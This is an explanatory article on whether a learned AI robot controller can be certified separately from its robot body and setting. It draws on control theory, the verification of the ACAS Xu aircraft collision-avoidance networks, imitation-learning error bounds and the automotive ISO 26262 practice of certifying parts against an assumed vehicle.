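# Certifying an AI controller separately from its robot and operating environment

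## What it means to certify a controller on its own

A robot controller is the software that decides how a machine moves. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote that software for one machine and one job, and whoever approved the machine approved the software with it. AI developers now supply manufacturers with trained models that can drive many different machines. Under separate certification, an independent body would approve such a model once, before anyone knows which machine it will drive or where. The car and aircraft industries already treat some parts roughly this way. It is not yet clear whether the approach can work for a learned model that moves a robot.

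Suppose a company sells one certified AI model for controlling robots to three manufacturers. Whether the certificate can satisfy all three depends on what it certifies. The first manufacturer builds an arm for factory benches and mostly wants to know which of its own tests it can skip. The second builds a wheeled base that carries linen and medicines through a hospital, and wants to know whether anyone checked how the model brakes with a full load on a wet floor. The third builds a humanoid for warehouses, and its problem is that cutting the power, the usual emergency response, makes a walking robot fall over.

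### Controller, body and setting

The *controller* is the software that turns sensor readings and goals into commands for a machine. Today it is often a learned model, whose mapping from observations to actions roboticists call a *policy*. The *body* is the machine that the controller drives: its sensors, motors, mechanics and low-level electronics. A humanoid with a different pair of hands counts as a different body. The *setting* is the place where the machine operates, the people and objects there, and the tasks it performs. The *integrator* is the organisation that installs a controller in a body for a setting. It may be the manufacturer, as with the three buyers above, or a separate firm that fits out a hospital.

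Controller and body run together in a *closed loop*. Each command moves the body, the movement changes what the sensors pick up, and the controller computes its next command from that. Let x be the state of the machine and its surroundings, o the sensor readings and u the command. Then:

o = h(x),  u = π(o),  next x = f(x, u, w)

Here w covers anything the setting introduces, such as a person stepping into the robot's path. The supplier delivers the controller π. The robot's body determines h, and the body and setting together determine f. Injuries and breakages are events in x, so nobody can identify them by examining π alone.

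Loops also run at very different speeds. In *HITCH* (2026), a vision-language model (VLM, a model that takes in images and text and produces text) operates a Unitree G1 humanoid in turns. Each turn takes seconds, and the model gets no new observation until its command has finished running. A vision-language-action model (VLA), which outputs robot motion, observes again after every short chunk of actions. The model in *HITCH* receives both the positions it commanded and the positions the robot's own sensors measured, so it can detect that an object blocked a hand or that a crouch fell short, but only after the command ends. If someone walks into the arm's path during a command, only the layers underneath the model can react in time.

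### Verification, assurance and certification

*Verification* means checking that a product meets its specification. *Assurance* is a justified case that the product is safe enough for a stated use, and engineers set it out as an *assurance case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence. *Certification* means that an outside authority or accredited body has examined the case and accepted it for a stated scope.

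A controller can meet its specification and still be unsafe. Suppose a specification requires that 99% of movements go as intended, and a controller passes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes a day at that rate, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. The verification is sound, but it shows very little about safety because the specification doesn't address the consequences of mistakes. Reichwein (2026) argues in *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer* that a picking robot that succeeds 97% of the time and never crushes a hand is fit to ship, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time but occasionally does something unrecoverable is not. He has a commercial interest, since he runs a company with provisional patents in this area, but his point holds regardless.

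*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, defines trustworthiness as a property of the deployed system, never of a model or component by itself. It ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, body, environment and range of tasks, and it warns that parts which each passed verification can still form an unsafe whole when their assumptions conflict. Under that definition, certifying a controller alone seems impossible. But the survey is less strict about evidence. It says that nobody may *presume* that evidence from one body stays valid after a material change, so anyone who wants to reuse the evidence must show that it still applies, which they might be able to do.

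### Three claims a certificate can make

"Certified separately" can stand for quite different promises:

1. The *universal claim*: the controller is safe in any body.
2. The *conditional claim*: the controller is safe in any body that meets listed conditions.
3. The *process claim*: the supplier developed the controller by a sound process, and the buyer has to make the safety case.

Safe(C, B, E) means that controller C is acceptably safe in body B and setting E. The universal claim is that Safe(C, B, E) holds for every B and every E. The conditional claim is that it holds for every pair (B, E) in a set that the supplier has written down. The process claim is about how the supplier worked and does not contain Safe.

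Almost no useful controller can satisfy the universal claim. Any command that moves a limb could injure a person standing nearby if the limb were longer or a motor were wired backwards. Even a controller that only ever ordered the machine to stop would fail, because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out, stopping can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load.

Even if a controller could learn its body before doing anything risky, the universal claim would still fail, because safety would depend on the robot having sensors good enough to learn from and making its first movements without hurting anyone. Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Body*, built something similar. They left the weights of a general-purpose VLM unchanged and gave it an explicit model of the robot's moving and functional parts, which starts from a single recorded movement outside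 the task and is revised as later evidence comes in. Across 32 trials on four real-robot tasks, the VLM reached 75% completion with this aid and 25% without it. The gap suggests that a general model has little reliable information about the particular robot it controls.

Under the conditional claim, the supplier shows that the controller is safe if certain conditions hold, and the integrator shows that they do hold. Engineers call each condition an *assumption of use*. For the hospital base, the list might include a stopping distance at full load, a maximum delay between camera and controller, and a floor without steps. The claim can fail if the integrator is mistaken about its own machine or if the list lacks a condition that matters. With a learned model, a missing condition is probably the worse fault, because no engineer wrote down what the model relies on. For example, its behaviour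 may depend on the height of the camera on the training robots without anyone having noticed. Each added condition makes the claim easier to defend but reduces the range of robot bodies it covers. If the list is long enough to describe one machine exactly, the controller is no longer certified separately from its robot.

The process claim is the easiest to support because an assessor can inspect how the supplier collected data, tested releases and handled reported faults without seeing a customer's robot. This inspection has some value to the three buyers, none of whom can audit a training run, but it leaves all their original questions unanswered.

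Reichwein takes the opposing side, writing, "Weights are portable. Qualification is not." He argues that changing the gripper changes the forces, and therefore the analysis of pinch points, the guarding and the timing of the emergency stop. He cites the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, which dropped the term "collaborative robot" and made collaboration a property of the application. His case is strong against the universal claim but weaker against the conditional one. He partly concedes this, saying he would soften his view if the coming standard for walking robots included a workable rule for revalidating a transferable controller whenever the body changes. Such a rule would be a way to enforce a conditional claim.

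### What the makers sell and what they promise

Rachman and colleagues describe an industry in which some robotics firms focus on the brain, others on the body, and a few try both. They report that about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and give a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. By comparison, they put the number of industrial robots in use at some 5 million, most of which repeat a single job.

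Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a brain supplier. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents three models. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that controls whole humanoids and other two-armed robots; the company showed it on Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid and a two-armed Franka platform. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a VLM that plans tasks and talks to people. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself and adapts to a new two-armed body within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even where shape, sensors and joints differ drastically. Google makes the software but not the robots (The Next Web, *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*). The robots come from partners such as Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, and more than 100 trusted testers are working with the software. The Next Web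 gives "one model, any body" as the shared ambition of Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, which are all building robot models.

That slogan is worded like the universal claim, but it is about capability, and the company promises far less about safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model's technical fact sheet, reports safety evaluations of collision rates, quality of motion and robustness to unfamiliar conditions on specific robot bodies. The company evaluated mainly standing two-armed robots, and it places the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control outside the model's current scope. It recommends that customers add low-level controllers for collision avoidance, balance and force, plus safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. If the seller in the example had published this sheet, the arm maker would have some relevant evidence (more if its product has two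 arms), and the other two buyers would see that the risks of their robots were explicitly excluded.

The terms for ER 2 are stricter. They forbid safety-critical uses, such as healthcare and transportation, and uses in other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage (Google DeepMind, 2026). Read literally, they rule out the hospital base and probably most robots strong enough to be useful near people. Yet ER 2 is the most widely released model in the line. Developers can use it through Google's public API, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, while the two VLAs are available only to selected partners and testers.

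Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, an older page from the 1.5 generation, is blunter. It warns prospective testers that the company has not tried its models on every make of robot and that safe use is "your responsibility". It adds that the models' ability to stop when a person comes near is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. Google's developer documentation of the same generation, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, also makes the developer responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe. These candid statements amount to something like the process claim with a few conditions attached, made by the supplier without an outside assessor.

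### When the controller is a general-purpose model

A company that trains a robot model at least knows that it is supplying one, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that its model will control a robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave several language models control of a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid, a simulated quadruped and a real Unitree Go2 robot dog. The interfaces ranged from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. This was an experiment, not a product for robot makers, but the same kind of model controlled very different robots.

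OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a general model. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and paintbrushes the following week, and that after five iterations it produced a remarkably good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The robotics company XDOF later tested Astra's successor on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, gives an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months before. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which various models had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts. A 41% success rate is still too low for a hospital to buy such a robot, but the model changed so quickly that a certificate for the September version would have covered a superseded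 model by November.

A common design for humanoids has three layers: a VLM interprets the instruction, a learned VLA turns it into commands, and a controller executes coordinated motion. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) from Stanford and Caltech asked whether the VLA was still necessary. Their system uses Astra to direct a walking robot by calling directly on a library of motor skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object or opening a drawer. Each skill returns a result, which Astra uses to choose its next step.

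The researchers put a Unitree G1 in a kitchen that the system had not seen before and told it to explore. Astra chose the viewpoints, then used the camera images, laser scans and joint positions to build a simulated copy of the room. Using this copy as its memory, the robot gathered coffee bags and threw away spoiled cartons. On another request, it fetched medicine from a drawer that was out of its view. Nobody collected training data in that kitchen or trained a further policy for it. Motor skills still moved the robot, but the system did not use the learned action layer that a supplier of robot models would otherwise sell.

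Certifying the controller on its own is difficult because it is now unclear where the controller begins and ends. OpenAI made the model, a university team assembled the skills, Unitree built the body, and the model produced the map of the kitchen on site. A certificate for Astra alone would cover choosing the drawer but not pulling it open. Huh and colleagues also designed the VLM to be replaceable, so an integrator could swap in another model without changing the skills. It is hard to see how OpenAI could list conditions for every body that a customer might connect.

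### Who would gain from separate certification

Suppliers have the most obvious interest in a separate certificate. If each of Google's hundred or so testers put the model in a different machine, approving whole systems would require about a hundred cases for every release. With a separate certificate, each integrator would still have to show that its robot body meets the certificate's conditions, but it could leave out the examination of the model, and the supplier could open its training records to one assessor instead of a hundred customers. The certificate would also make clearer where the supplier's responsibility ends, which matters while product liability and warranty law remain untested on such machines, as Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* observes.

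An integrator would gain evidence that it cannot produce itself. It is now responsible for making the robot safe and knows its own machine well, but it has no access to the model's training data and often no staff who can test a large model for dangerous behaviour. Given a list of conditions, the maker of the hospital base could check whether its brakes are good enough for the model before signing a contract.

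Certifying a controller separately appeals to regulators partly because one expert team could examine a model that runs in many products. When a fault appears in one body, the authority could also look up which other machines carry the same controller. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, judge current robot rules ill-suited to machines with high autonomy and continuous learning, and they recommend mandatory testing and certification together with clearer liability. They also find that the European Union's AI Act and its machinery rules already overlap in confusing ways. A new certificate that fits poorly with these rules could add to the confusion. The worse risk is that a buyer mistakes a process claim for a conditional one. If a humanoid maker skips its own fall tests because the model is certified, its product is more dangerous than it would have been without the certificate.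 An authority would therefore need to state the kind of claim, and any conditions, on the face of the certificate.

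## Why a controller's safety depends on the body it drives

Under the conditional claim, a supplier lists what its controller needs from a body, and the integrator checks the body against that list. The integrator usually can't check each item separately, because the properties of a body act together through the feedback loop, and a machine can meet every item and still go out of control.

### One controller, four bodies

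Suppose a controller holds a robot hand at a marked point by commanding a movement back in proportion to the error that the sensors measure. If the loop ran instantly, the error would shrink smoothly to zero. In a real machine, the camera takes time to deliver an image, the software to process it, and the motors to respond, so the hand is always correcting an error from a moment ago. When the hand is close to the point, it still gets the push meant for a larger error, so it overshoots and the controller has to bring it back from the other side.

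The simplest equation for such a loop is:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

Here x is the position error, k is the rate at which the machine corrects it, and τ is the total delay. The loop settles only if k·τ is below π/2, or about 1.571. Above that limit, the error swings back and forth by growing amounts. At the limit, it swings at a constant size, x = cos(ωt), so its rate of change, −ω·sin(ωt), must equal −k·cos(ωt − ωτ). The sizes match only if ω = k, and the timing matches only if the delay is a quarter of a swing, or ωτ = π/2, which together give k·τ = π/2.

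Suppose the supplier tunes its controller on a body with k = 5 per second and τ = 0.1 s, and three customers then install it in their own robots.

| Body | k (per second) | τ (seconds) | k·τ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | settles |
| Longer delay | 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | settles, after many swings |
| Motors 1.5 times as strong | 7.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | settles |
| Both changes | 7.5 | 0.25 | 1.875 | oscillates ever more widely |

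The controller is identical in all four rows. In the last body, a full swing takes about a second and each swing is about 1.6 times as wide as the one before, so a one-centimetre error passes ten centimetres in roughly five seconds. Real motors have limits, so the growth would stop somewhere, but the arm could still injure someone standing beside it.

An assessor who varied one property at a time would correctly find that the delay can rise to 0.31 s and, separately, that the motors can be 3.1 times as strong. But a certificate that listed these as two separate limits would allow a body with a delay of 0.3 s and motors three times as strong, whose k·τ is 4.5, nearly three times the loop's limit. Control engineers traditionally quote one margin for the strength of the response and another for its timing, and compute each while holding the other fixed. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020)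 describes a measure that lets both vary together, because both vary in any real feedback loop.

Because the equation for this loop has only two parameters, it is easy to see that the certificate should limit their product. Nobody has such an equation for a learned policy, and the unwritten conditions the policy relies on may matter only in combination. Testing every combination of ten properties with two possible values each would require 1,024 different bodies.

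### The ACAS Xu networks

Aviation researchers have met the same difficulty with real neural networks. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, picks one of five advisories every second: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which asks for no turn. The original design looks up the advisory in a table of more than 2 GB, large enough to be a problem for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 MB.

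In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues checked these networks against ten properties. Each property concerns inputs and outputs only. One, for example, is that the networks never answer "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Their solver searches for an input that breaks the property, and if it can prove that none exists, the property holds for every possible input in the region, which no number of simulations could establish. Six of the ten properties held on every network tested. The remaining four gave a more mixed picture:

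- One held on 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more.
- One failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers report that this later proved acceptable, since the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory.
- One failed on the single network it concerned and exposed a mismatch with the original table, to be fixed by retraining.
- One stayed undecided.

This was a considerable achievement for 2017, but none of the ten properties covers what the aircraft does after it receives an advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They then worked backwards from all the states in which the two aircraft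 are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation. For each state, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this step until no positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. To keep the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. Whenever they found a collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

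The search usually found real collisions within a minute. In one, the protected aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back. Safety depended on speed. Bak and Tran checked 3.7 million cases and proved the rounded version of the system safe for a protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They also found that the original networks led to a near mid-air collision at 964.1 feet per second. An aircraft's speed depends partly on its airframe, so a certificate for these networks would have to name the aircraft's speed range even under ideal assumptions.

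Ordinary testing would probably have missed much of this. Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number developers had earlier used to evaluate the networks. When the aircraft were approaching each other vertically as well as horizontally, a batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, so more than nine batches in ten would have contained none.

Other researchers have had better results by stating the body's limits in the proof. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) had already proved that similar networks were safe for aircraft whose motion stays within stated bounds. Relaxing those bounds revealed potentially unsafe encounters.

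Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed how checks on a network's inputs and outputs can help prove that the whole control loop is safe. They start from a set of manoeuvres that earlier work had proved safe, for unlimited time, given the aircraft's equations of motion. Their test requires the network to choose one of the permitted manoeuvres in every state that the proof covers. A network that passes is safe in the loop. They applied the test to networks that give climb and descent advisories, with an intruder in level flight. The networks passed when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend" and failed for the other six. In one failure, the advisory switched from a climb to a descent, and a near collision followed six seconds later. A partial search of encounters where the intruder was not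 in level flight found counterexamples even for the two cases that had passed.

Checking the network alone can establish that the control loop is safe, provided that the property being checked comes from a proof about the body. This supports separate certification only partly, because using the controller on an aircraft that climbs more slowly requires redoing the proof and deriving a new property.

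Input-output guarantees continue to improve. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) pairs a network with a small table that stores every grid point where the network's answer is wrong. Together they match the original full table at all grid points, and for horizontal advisories they take up almost a thousandth of the space. This makes the compression trustworthy, but whether the original table keeps a particular aircraft safe depends on how that aircraft flies.

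Proofs about the whole loop remain hard to scale. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a faster method but still calls scalability the central obstacle, because the best current solvers can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems. The largest network Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 units. A VLA is many orders of magnitude larger, and it works from camera images, which nobody can describe with an exact equation.

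### Why accuracy on recorded data is weak evidence

Developers of learned controllers can more easily measure accuracy on recordings, by showing the policy what an expert saw and counting how often it picks the expert's action. Such a test is *open-loop*, meaning that the policy's output does not affect the next frame of the recording. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two car-driving models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive.

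Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, supplied the classic explanation. In imitation learning a policy learns by copying demonstrations. Suppose that in the situations an expert gets into, the policy errs with probability ε at each step, and that a task takes T steps. The first error then comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it takes the robot into a situation that no demonstration covered, and the robot stays lost for the remaining T − t + 1 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) adds up these losses:

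expected loss = Σ ε(1−ε)^(t−1)·(T − t + 1) ≤ min(T, ε·T²), summing over t = 1 to T

With an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, the worst case is about 4.9 lost steps. If each error lost only one step, the figure would be 0.1. In a task of 200 steps, the worst case rises to about 19. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems actually reach this quadratic growth.

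The same paper gives a condition under which the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost is then at most u·T·ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the policy gets into. To achieve a low ε, the researchers let the policy run, recorded the situations it reached, asked the expert what to do in them, and retrained the policy on the enlarged data. Both u and ε depend on the body. When the hospital base drifts a few centimetres off its line, an expert can steer it back, so u is small. Once the humanoid has begun to fall, even an expert may be unable to save it, so u may be large. The situations that determine ε can be recorded only after the policy has run in some body.

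Better training on recordings alone can help too. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the loss need grow only linearly with T, with no further expert advice, under these conditions:

- The expert is deterministic, and the learner's class of possible policies includes the expert's own.
- The same policy, with the same parameters, serves every step.
- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy according to how little probability it gave the expert's action.

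The argument requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly most of the time. A learner can do that with chess moves but not with motor commands, which can take any value in a range. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that with such commands the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a machine that recovers from small disturbances by itself. In their proof, the learner faces two possible bodies, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own body stable but would destabilise the other body, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which body it has. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrations well will destabilise one of the two bodies.

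The result has exceptions, including policies that act in chunks, as VLAs do. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent the exponential growth of errors, provided that the body is stable without any feedback from the policy. Making fewer decisions is apparently not the reason, since *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that policies which decide at every step, but from old observations, do about as well. Robot arms often meet Zhang and colleagues' condition because a fast low-level controller makes the joints track the positions the policy commands. That controller is part of the body, so a supplier whose model relies on chunking is making an assumption about electronics that another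 company designed. For bodies that are unstable without feedback, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in every case. Zhang and colleagues' remedy for such bodies is to add noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the data include recoveries.

Open-loop tests give some indication of how well a system will drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight self-driving systems on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, which lets each system drive in simulation. The overall scores have a rank correlation of 0.90, while older measures of distance from the expert's path show no reliable correlation. But some systems rank differently on the two benchmarks, and the collision part of the NAVSIM score correlates at only 0.45 with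 driving performance. A buyer could reasonably use a score like NAVSIM's to shorten a list of suppliers, but it is weaker evidence for a safety certificate, which depends most on how well the score predicts collisions.

### Guarantees that cover many bodies

Control theorists could object that this overstates the problem, since they have used proofs to certify controllers for whole classes of bodies for decades. The two most relevant results are both conditional claims of the kind that separate certification needs.

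A system is *passive* if it can never release more energy than it received plus what it stored at the start. When two passive systems push on each other, the combination is also passive. *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* (2021) states this as the passivity theorem, which has no equivalent for other notions of stability. If one of the two systems also steadily dissipates energy, the pair is stable.

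A controller can imitate a spring and a damper by applying the force F = −Kx − Dv to a hand of mass m at position x and velocity v. The total energy, E = ½mv² + ½Kx², changes at the rate −Dv², which is never positive, so the hand comes to rest whatever its mass. A customer could double the weight of the arm and the proof would still hold, without a test of the new combination of controller and arm.

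Colgate and Hogan showed in 1988 that passivity is also necessary for stable contact with unknown surroundings. If a controlled robot is not passive at the point where it touches the world, some passive object will make it unstable on contact. Passive objects include floors, tables and parcels, but not necessarily other powered robots. *Converse passivity theorems* (2017) recounts that Colgate and Hogan proved the result for linear systems with one input and one output, and that later work extended it to nonlinear systems.

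The condition is strict, and real machines easily violate it. A spring force that arrives late pushes in the direction of motion for part of every swing, which adds energy. This is what went wrong in the delayed loop above. *Robot Impedance Control and Passivity Analysis* (2014) finds that poorly chosen controller settings can also destroy passivity. Guaranteeing passivity also reduces performance. *A Planning and Control Framework for Humanoid Systems* (2017) notes that the standard test in digital control is conservative, since a device may fail it and still be stable.

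The other result measures how far apart two bodies are. Glenn Vinnicombe's ν-gap, a refinement of the earlier gap metric, assigns any two linear bodies a distance between 0 and 1. A controller that stabilises a body does so with a margin b on the same scale. *Extension of the ν-metric* (2010) gives the theorem: if a controller stabilises body P₁ with margin b, and P₂ lies at a distance of less than b from P₁, the controller also stabilises P₂. For a single input and output, let P be the body's response to a command that oscillates at frequency ω, and C the controller's response. Then:

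b = smallest value over all ω of |1 + PC| / (√(1+|P|²)·√(1+|C|²))

distance = largest value over all ω of |P₁ − P₂| / (√(1+|P₁|²)·√(1+|P₂|²))

(The full definition adds a technical condition, and sets the distance to 1 for any pair that fails it.)

With the rate k counted as part of the body, these formulas give the original loop a margin of about 0.40. The body with stronger motors is at a distance of 0.20 from the original, so the theorem certifies it. The body with both changes is at 0.65, so the theorem correctly does not certify it, although it passed the two separate limits. The body with only the longer delay is at 0.56, so it is not certified either, even though its loop is stable. The test is cautious because it has to hold for every controller with a given margin. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (2026) shows how to estimate the distance from measurements, which would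 let an integrator check its own machine without an exact model of it.

These are the best precedents for separate certification, and a supplier of simple controllers could build a certificate on them today. They don't carry over to robot models, for two reasons. The first is that a stable robot can still be unsafe. A stable arm moves smoothly to its target position even if a person is in the way. Neither theorem also limits how far a hand may overshoot before it settles, and a few centimetres can be dangerous near someone's face.

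Learned policies also rarely meet the conditions. The ν-gap theorem concerns linear systems, and a policy that turns images and spoken instructions into motion is highly nonlinear, so it has no margin b. Passivity does extend to nonlinear controllers, and researchers can design a learned controller to be passive. *Generation of Conservative Dynamical Systems Based on Stiffness Encoding* (2024) develops an approach that requires the learned field of motion to be *conservative*, meaning that the work done between two points is the same along every path. Ordinary training on demonstrations does not enforce this property.

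Engineers can put a stable tracking controller underneath the learned model and prove properties of that controller. The proof doesn't cover the model, which still chooses where the hand goes, and the tracking controller usually belongs to the maker of the body. But the model's supplier can ask for a definite condition, such as "The joints follow position commands with no more than this delay and this overshoot, at every permitted load." The arm maker could measure this on its own bench, and the supplier could make it one half of a contract between the model and the body.

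## How the car industry certifies parts for an assumed vehicle

Car makers have bought parts on conditions like these for years. A supplier of microcontrollers or communication libraries sells to many manufacturers and usually has to finish its product before any of them has designed the vehicle. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for *functional safety* (protection against faults in electrical and electronic systems), allows the supplier to develop the part as a *safety element out of context*. The supplier assumes a vehicle, makes the part safe for that vehicle and passes the assumptions on to whoever installs it. Part 10 of the standard (ISO, 2018), which contains guidance but no requirements, covers the method and gives a complete system, a hardware component and a software component as examples.

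Certification is mostly a private arrangement. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide by the German electrical industry's association, notes that ISO 26262 is neither a law nor a condition of vehicle approval. Manufacturers follow it because most supply contracts require it and because, after an accident, a court may treat it as the minimum state of the art. The US aviation regulator issues acceptance letters for reusable software, but no authority does this for car parts. The guide adds that there is no qualification scheme for assessors, so the industry relies on their experience and reputation.

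### From an assumed hazard to a safety manual

Suppose a supplier trains a controller that uses camera images to keep a car in its lane, but has no customer yet. A vehicle maker would normally start with the hazards of its own design. The supplier of an out-of-context part has no vehicle design to examine, so it assumes the hazards, safety goals and integrity level, as Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) describes. Here the assumed hazard is that the controller steers the car out of its lane at motorway speed, and the safety goal is that the car never leaves its lane unless the driver wants it to.

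The *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) determines how rigorously a company must develop a part and how independent its reviewers must be. It depends on three ratings, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive).
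- *Exposure* runs from E1 to E4 and rates how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
- *Controllability* runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The standard combines the three ratings in a table, but adding them gives the same result whenever severity and controllability are at least 1. A sum of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest level. A lower sum means *quality management* (QM), for which ordinary good engineering is enough. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of each ASIL: both rear lights failing (A), a brake light failing (B), some kinds of unintended braking (C) and an airbag going off without a crash (D).

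The supplier rates its hazard S3, because leaving the lane at 130 km/h can kill, and E4, because cars often use motorways. It chooses C2, on the grounds that a driver who is holding the wheel can normally steer back. The three numbers add up to 9, so the supplier develops the controller to ASIL C.

From the safety goal, the supplier derives requirements for the controller itself. One might be to keep the car within 30 cm of the lane's centre, and another to warn the driver and release the steering gradually if the lane lines disappear. The controller can meet these requirements only in some vehicles and on some roads, so the supplier writes down five assumptions of use:

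1. The camera sits behind the middle of the windscreen, 1.2 to 1.4 metres above the road.
2. The front wheels reach a commanded angle within 0.2 seconds at any permitted load.
3. The controller steers only at speeds between 60 and 130 km/h.
4. A driver has both hands on the wheel and can overpower the steering motor.
5. The vehicle is on a divided motorway with painted lines on both sides of the lane.

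The supplier then builds the controller and tests it under the assumed conditions, perhaps in a few cars of its own. It can check the controller's software design, fault detection and robustness, but it can't test a customer's complete vehicle. According to Intertek, the supplier has to declare every step of the standard it left out or reduced, justify each change and explain why the part is still safe.

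The part comes with a *safety manual*, which contains the requirements the supplier assumed, the conditions the vehicle must meet, and instructions for installing, configuring and testing the part. The supplier also prepares a safety case, but it covers only the assumed requirements. ZVEI notes that these hold only if the vehicle satisfies every applicable assumption. For the same reason, Intertek cautions that such a part is not inherently ASIL-certified. The supplier developed it to an assumed level, which becomes valid only once the vehicle maker has integrated the part.

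### The van maker's checks

A van maker now wants the controller for a delivery van. ZVEI lists what it has to do. It derives safety requirements from its own vehicle and compares them with those the supplier assumed. It checks each assumption of use, follows the safety manual or justifies any departure from it, and finds another way to meet the requirements that the part doesn't cover. For the five assumptions, the check might come out like this:

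| Assumption | The van | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera at 1.2 to 1.4 m | Camera at 2.0 m | No |
| Wheels respond within 0.2 s | 0.5 s when fully loaded | No |
| 60 to 130 km/h | Limited to 120 km/h; steering assistance switches off below 60 | Yes |
| Driver holding the wheel | Courier drives; a sensor detects hands on the wheel | Yes |
| Divided motorway with lane lines | Map data block the controller on other roads | Yes |

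The camera height matters because a single camera can judge the distance to a point on the road by how far below the horizon it appears. If software is designed for a camera at 1.3 metres and the real one is at 2.0, it calculates every distance on the road as 0.65 of its true value. A van 40 cm off centre seems to be only 26 cm off, so the controller corrects too weakly. A trained network may not follow this geometry exactly, which makes its reaction harder to predict.

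The slow steering has the opposite effect. The simple loop from the previous section settles only if k·τ, the correction rate times the total delay, is below about 1.571. Suppose that in the supplier's car at top speed, k is 3 per second and τ is 0.3 seconds, including 0.2 for the steering, which makes k·τ 0.9. In the van, τ is 0.6 seconds, but the misjudged distances reduce k to 1.95, so k·τ is 1.17 and the van settles after some swaying. If the van maker notices and fixes only the camera problem, k returns to 3 and k·τ rises to 1.8, so the van swings ever more widely across its lane and is more dangerous than it was with both problems.

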